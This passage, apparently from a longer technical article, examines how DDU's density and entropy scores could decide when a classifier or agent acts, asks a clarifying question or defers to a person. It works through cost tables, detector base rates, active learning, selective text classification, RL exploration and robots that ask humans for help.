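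Mao and colleagues also tried to repair novelty detection directly. They generated artificial features near class boundaries and trained the network to give them a different energy from familiar images. With PSSCL and 50% noise, this raised the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.959 and accuracy from 95.6% to 96.3%. Detection of novel images that resemble the training classes improved less consistently. The largest reported gain, from 0.826 to 0.962 with human labels, is doubtful. Five of the six methods each have the same AUROC on two different sets of human labels, which suggests a copying error in the table.

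## Can the two scores decide when a system asks or defers?

A digit reader that is unsure about an input can respond in more than one way. It can ask the writer of a scrawl which digit they meant, or it can pass the input to a person, who will recognize a shoe. Asking whether the shoe is a 4 or a 9 achieves nothing. DDU's two scores suggest a rule for choosing the response:

- If the density is high and the entropy is low, act on the prediction.
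- If both are high, seek more information about this input, for example by asking a question or reading the rest of the postcode.
- If the density is low, hand the input over, or request a label for it and add it to the training set.

Robot learning had a similar rule before DDU. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014) gives a robot one threshold for its distance from the nearest training example and another for its classifier's confidence. The robot asks its teacher for a demonstration in both unfamiliar and ambiguous states, whereas the rule above responds to each differently. How much this helps depends on the drawbacks of each response.

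### Costs for the four points

Suppose a mistake costs 10, a handover 1 and a clarifying question 0.5. Suppose also that a question always settles an ambiguous digit, and that the two distant points in the earlier two-dimensional example are shoes, so naming any digit is a mistake. A system that uses entropy alone can't tell (2, 0) from (2, 6), so it hands over both:

| Features | Response with both scores | Cost | Response with entropy alone | Cost |
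|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | act | 0.003 | act | 0.003 |
| (2, 0) | ask | 0.5 | hand over | 1 |
| (2, 6) | hand over | 1 | hand over | 1 |
| (−6, 0) | hand over | 1 | act | 10 |
| Total | | 2.5 | | 12.0 |

Of the 9.5 saved, 9 comes from (−6, 0), where a system using entropy alone accepts a shoe as a clear 4. Treating the scrawl at (2, 0) differently from a shoe saves only 0.5. With entropy alone, the total would still be 12.0 if the system asked about both uncertain points and handed over the shoe after a useless answer. With density alone, the total would be 7.0, because the system would guess at (2, 0) and be wrong half the time.

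The costs also determine the thresholds. If the probabilities are right, acting costs on average 10 times the chance of a mistake, so asking costs less once that chance exceeds 5%. With two classes, a 5% chance corresponds to an entropy of 0.20. The cutoff of 0.5 used earlier corresponds to a 20% chance, which is too high for these costs. At (1.5, 0), for example, the entropy is 0.37 and the chance of a mistake is 12%, so acting costs 1.2 on average, more than twice as much as asking.

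With more than two classes, entropy is a less reliable guide to the chance of a mistake. Probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) have an entropy of 0.50 and a 0.2 chance of a mistake. If one digit has probability 0.9 and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is higher, at 0.54, but the chance of a mistake is 0.1. When the losses from mistakes and from deferring are known, a system should therefore use the largest probability to decide whether to act.

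Asking a question doesn't always help, either. If an answer settles the matter with probability $r$, and the system hands over the input otherwise, the expected loss from asking is $0.5 + (1-r)$. This is lower than the loss from handing over the input immediately only if $r$ is above one half.

The advantage of density depends on the distant points being shoes. Suppose they are instead digits in unusual lighting, and the classifier labels them as accurately as digits in normal light. The handover at (−6, 0) then adds 1 to the loss without preventing an error, so the loss is 2.5 for the rule with both scores and 2.0 for entropy alone. Handing over low-density inputs reduces the loss only if the classifier would get more than 10% of them wrong, and density often predicted mistakes poorly on shifted data.

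### When novel inputs are rare

Two of the four points are novel, but in most applications nearly all inputs are familiar. Suppose 50 of 10,000 inputs are novel, and a detector flags 95% of the novel inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. On average, it flags 47.5 novel inputs and 497.5 familiar ones, so only about 9% of the 545 inputs handed over are novel. If 500 of the 10,000 inputs were novel, half of those handed over would be novel, even though the detector's AUROC would be the same.

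With the costs above, using this detector raises the total cost. Suppose the classifier makes a mistake on every novel input it accepts and on no familiar ones. Without the detector, the 50 mistakes cost 500. With it, the handovers cost 545 and the 2.5 missed novel inputs cost another 25, for a total of 570.

A stricter threshold solves the problem. The table shows the same detector at different thresholds, assuming that the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread:

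| Familiar inputs flagged | Novel inputs caught (of 50) | Genuine share of handovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | – | 500 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 9% | 570 |
| 1% | 41.6 | 29% | 225 |
| 0.1% | 29.0 | 74% | 249 |

Flagging 1% of familiar inputs instead of 5% misses three times as many novel ones but costs less than half as much.

This is an unusually good detector, with an AUROC of 0.99. DDU's AUROC was 0.913 at distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. Under the same assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.913 would catch only 61% of novel inputs while flagging 5% of familiar ones, and fewer than 6% of the inputs it handed over would actually be novel.

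However, a handover isn't wasted if the classifier would have misread a familiar input. In the 5% row, the detector would break even if the classifier would have misread 7 of the roughly 498 familiar inputs that the detector flags. Unusual handwriting could easily cause that many mistakes.

A threshold that flags many states can also make sense if each handover uses few resources. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) describes a control system that combines a fast controller with a slower planner and uses a Mahalanobis score to detect unfamiliar states. One of its default thresholds is the median score of familiar states, which flags about half of them. This would be impractical if every flag called a person, but may be reasonable if a flag only uses computing time. Another version counts a state as familiar only if the fast controller earns at least as much reward there as an expert controller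 does at the same step. This makes the detector more relevant to the decision, because it is then meant to detect states where the fast controller does badly rather than states that are merely unusual.

### Choosing which examples to label

Low density can also be a reason to request a training label. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ResNet-18 networks. Each run began with 20 randomly chosen labelled digits. At every step, they added the five digits with the highest uncertainty and retrained the network, until it had 300 labels. They compared density with softmax entropy and with the two scores from an ensemble of three networks:

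| Score | Labels needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ensemble, mutual information | 155 |
| Density | 160 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 185 |
| Softmax entropy | 245 |

Density needed 35% fewer labels than softmax entropy. It needed only one more step than mutual information, and each step meant training one network instead of three. On CIFAR-10, in runs from 1,000 to 20,000 labels, density again clearly beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

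The difference was larger when most of the pool was ambiguous, with 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 examples from Ambiguous-MNIST. Selecting examples by DDU's density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while selecting them by softmax entropy gave at most 50%. SNGP, DUQ and the density of a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU. The ensemble did well with mutual information, but with predictive entropy it fell further behind DDU as the training set grew.

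Softmax entropy wastes labels here because labelling a scrawl doesn't make it less ambiguous. A good network still gives an evenly ambiguous shape probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) after training on a hundred labels for it, so similar shapes stay at the top of the list and get the next labels too. An unfamiliar but clear way of writing a 7 drops down the list once the network has learned it. Ordinary digits are also scarce in this pool, so even a random choice of 280 labels would include fewer than five of them.

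The pool may exaggerate this problem. If it contains each ambiguous image ten times, as Dirty-MNIST's training set does, the copies have the same entropy, so a single step could use all five labels on copies of one image. The pool also lacks the ambiguous digits most likely to be selected by a novelty score, because the dataset's filter removed them. Selecting by density may miss the remaining ones partly because they came from an autoencoder, whose images tend to be smoother than handwriting.

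None of these pools contained images from outside the classes. In a pool collected from the web, many of the lowest-density images might be shoes. Labelling them would be useful if the system should learn to recognize shoes, but if it only has to read digits, selecting images by low density would waste labels on shoes, just as selecting by high entropy wastes them on scrawls.

Newer results give less support for choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty. The *probly* benchmark ran active learning on two tabular datasets and on CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 at a time. Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty on all three. The strongest strategy was margin sampling, which picks the inputs whose two most probable classes are closest in probability.

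On the tabular data, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most didn't beat one trained on randomly chosen examples. Ensembles did better on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they are better classifiers. When trained on randomly chosen examples, they matched an ordinary network that used margin sampling.

The *probly* team suggests that labels near the boundary between classes help to locate it, even if the inputs there are partly ambiguous. This is plausible when few inputs are hopelessly ambiguous, as in CIFAR-10, but not for a pool with 60 scrawls per ordinary digit. The benchmark also shows that margin sampling, which uses the same softmax probabilities, would have been a stronger baseline for testing density than the softmax entropy Mukhoti and colleagues used.

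### Deferring doubtful texts to people

Selective prediction lets a classifier abstain on some inputs. In content moderation, for example, it can handle the clear messages and leave the doubtful ones to human moderators. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) tests whether combining DDU's density with a softmax score improves this division.

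Their method replaces each score with a rank, so that the two are on the same scale. High-density inputs are ranked by the softmax score alone, with the clear ones compared only with other familiar inputs, which keeps them near the safe end. Every other input gets a weighted average of its two ranks:

$$u(x) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{density}}(x) + \alpha\,R_{\text{softmax}}(x)$$

Suppose 1,000 messages are ranked from lowest to highest on each score, and one ranks 900th for novelty but 200th for softmax uncertainty. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its combined rank is 550. DDU's rule would defer this message because it is novel, ignoring its softmax score. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that this discards information, because classifiers often still make meaningful predictions on somewhat unfamiliar inputs.

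They used eight datasets, five of which contain toxic or hateful messages, and two language models, ELECTRA and BERT. To evaluate each uncertainty score, they sorted predictions from most to least certain and added up the losses among the predictions kept at every possible cutoff. Lower values are better, and values are comparable only within a dataset. The results below are averages over five ELECTRA training runs. The softmax score is one minus the largest probability, and using entropy instead gave very similar results.

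| Dataset | Softmax | Density | Hybrid | Train–test difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 76.3 | 63.9 | 0.00 |
| SST-5 | 446 | 448 | 429 | 0.00 |
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 0.02 |
| 20 News Groups | 433 | 398 | 371 | 0.08 |
| Twitter | 887 | 915 | 870 | 0.35 |
| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 379 | 0.66 |
| Jigsaw | 112 | 171 | 110 | 0.69 |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,711 | 3,514 | 0.75 |

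The hybrid did best on all eight datasets with ELECTRA and on five of eight with BERT. With ELECTRA, its largest gain over the better single score was 10%, on ToxiGen. On ImplicitHate and Amazon the gains were below 1%, much smaller than the variation between training runs. The hybrid adds less than 5% to the model's running time, whereas the deep ensemble in the comparison adds 400%.

The hybrid's design gives it some advantage. The team tuned the hybrid's three settings on held-out examples to minimize the same measure. With suitable settings, it reproduces either single score, so it should rarely do much worse than the better one. The search also let at most a fifth of the training examples count as familiar, so most inputs probably received the weighted average. The results therefore support averaging the two scores more than they support DDU's rule of switching between them.

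The last column of the table shows how well a simple classifier could tell test texts from training texts by their features, where 1 is perfect. The hybrid gained least on the datasets where test and training texts differed most, probably because density ranks mistakes poorly under shift and so had little to add. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' results, the softmax score beat density on all four datasets with the largest differences. This contradicts their suggestion that mistakes on those datasets come mainly from novel inputs and that density already handles such inputs well.

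The Twitter test set tests ambiguity more directly, because the team built it from messages on which annotators strongly disagreed. The softmax score beat density on this set with both language models, as expected if the softmax score captures ambiguity better.

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) later studied abstention on medical texts, comparing hybrid scores with density and softmax scores on tasks such as predicting which patients would die. The hybrid scores were often but not always the best.

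A single ordinary network is hard to beat when the only choice is between answering and abstaining. It was highly competitive in *probly*'s selective prediction test on ImageNet, which used total uncertainty for most methods. Abstaining only requires a good ranking of likely mistakes, regardless of whether they come from ambiguity or novelty.

The distinction matters if each score triggers its own response. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), which studies when classifiers should abstain, lists one score as epistemic that is computed by averaging the class probabilities over several dropout runs and subtracting the largest average from 1. If every run gives a scrawl probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), this score is 0.5, the highest possible with two classes, even though the runs agree perfectly. A system that abstains on high scores would handle the scrawl sensibly, but one that requests training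 labels for high-scoring inputs would collect more scrawls like it.

Kumar and colleagues used separate scores to decide when to run a larger pedestrian detector, and this saved more computation than a single combined score did.

### Noisy rewards and untried actions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn reward. The agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn whether they are good, but it learns little from repeating an action with random results once it has estimated their average.

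Suppose action A always pays 6, while action B pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. If an agent draws a possible reward for each action from that action's aleatoric distribution and picks the action with the higher draw, it will pick B half the time however long it trains, because B's draw is 10 half the time. If the agent instead draws from its uncertainty about each action's *average* reward, it settles on A once it knows that the averages are 6 and 5.

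In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues compared these strategies on three small simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. They combined a standard agent with four uncertainty methods: dropout, an ensemble, a Gaussian process on learned features, and an evidential network that estimates the density of its features. The Gaussian process doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. With the other three methods, agents that sampled from epistemic uncertainty learned from substantially fewer trials than agents that sampled from aleatoric uncertainty, and generally earned more reward in testing, including in environments with added noise.

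The Gaussian process and the evidential network, which both work with learned features, were also much better at detecting states made of pure noise. The dropout and ensemble agents detected these states poorly, even though they are an easy kind of novelty. These results show that it matters which uncertainty guides exploration. They don't show that an agent needs both scores, because the better strategy used only the epistemic one and the agents could not ask for help.

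### Agents that ask for help

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested when an agent should hand control to an expert. Their benchmark has 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent faces conditions that differ from its training. It can hand over control at any step and take it back later, but each step under the expert's control reduces the reward.

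They compared scores computed from the agent's output, such as softmax entropy, with a novelty detector called Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar states into a small sphere and treats a state's distance from the centre as its novelty. The output-based scores did significantly better in 10 of the 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and in several, handing over control at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods.

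Each threshold rule in this comparison uses one score, so the benchmark doesn't test DDU's rule. Danesh and colleagues also trained handover policies by reinforcement learning, with access to the expert and the test conditions, which a deployed system wouldn't have. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's features or output probabilities. The features may therefore lack some of the information needed to decide on a handover, or make it hard to extract. A density fitted to those features, as in DDU, would have the same limitation.

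Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, come closer to the three-way rule, although they don't use feature density. Their robot generates ten possible action sequences, and a learned model predicts the result of each. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, describes these results in words. Another assigns a probability to each distinct result and to the option "none of the above". The system keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff:

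| Options kept | Response |
|---|---|
| One action | Carry it out |
| Several options | Ask the user what they meant |
| Only "none of the above" | Ask a person to correct the robot's movement, and train on the correction |

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses examples with known answers to control how often the correct answer is left out. For each of 80 calibration tasks, the team found the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option. They set the cutoff so that about 85% of tasks would keep all their correct options. That rate is guaranteed only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, so the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of novelty missing from those tasks.

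In one experiment, the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, sometimes after an ambiguous instruction such as "move the cup to a bin". An earlier method that picks an action without calibration raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over the unaided robot. Adding calibration and letting the robot ask questions raised it by another 15 points, or three more successes in the 20 trials per condition.

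The team also compared how much human help the robot needed. In one alternative, a person watched the robot and intervened when they saw fit. In the other, the robot asked for help whenever an ensemble of networks disagreed about the next movement.

| Average share of steps with human help | Cup | Inserting a block | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way rule | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| Person decides | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
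| Ensemble disagreement | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The ensemble probably asked too often because its networks can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when several grasps would work. Part of the three-way rule's advantage comes from the scoring, which counts a question as a single step of help. The other two methods had no option that counted as so little help, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving comes from better uncertainty estimates.

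This robot gets its signals for ambiguity and inability from a single set of probabilities. A digit classifier's softmax can't do the same because it has no "none of the above" option, which is why DDU needs a separate density. But "none of the above" isn't quite the same as novelty, since a robot can also lack a suitable action in a familiar scene.
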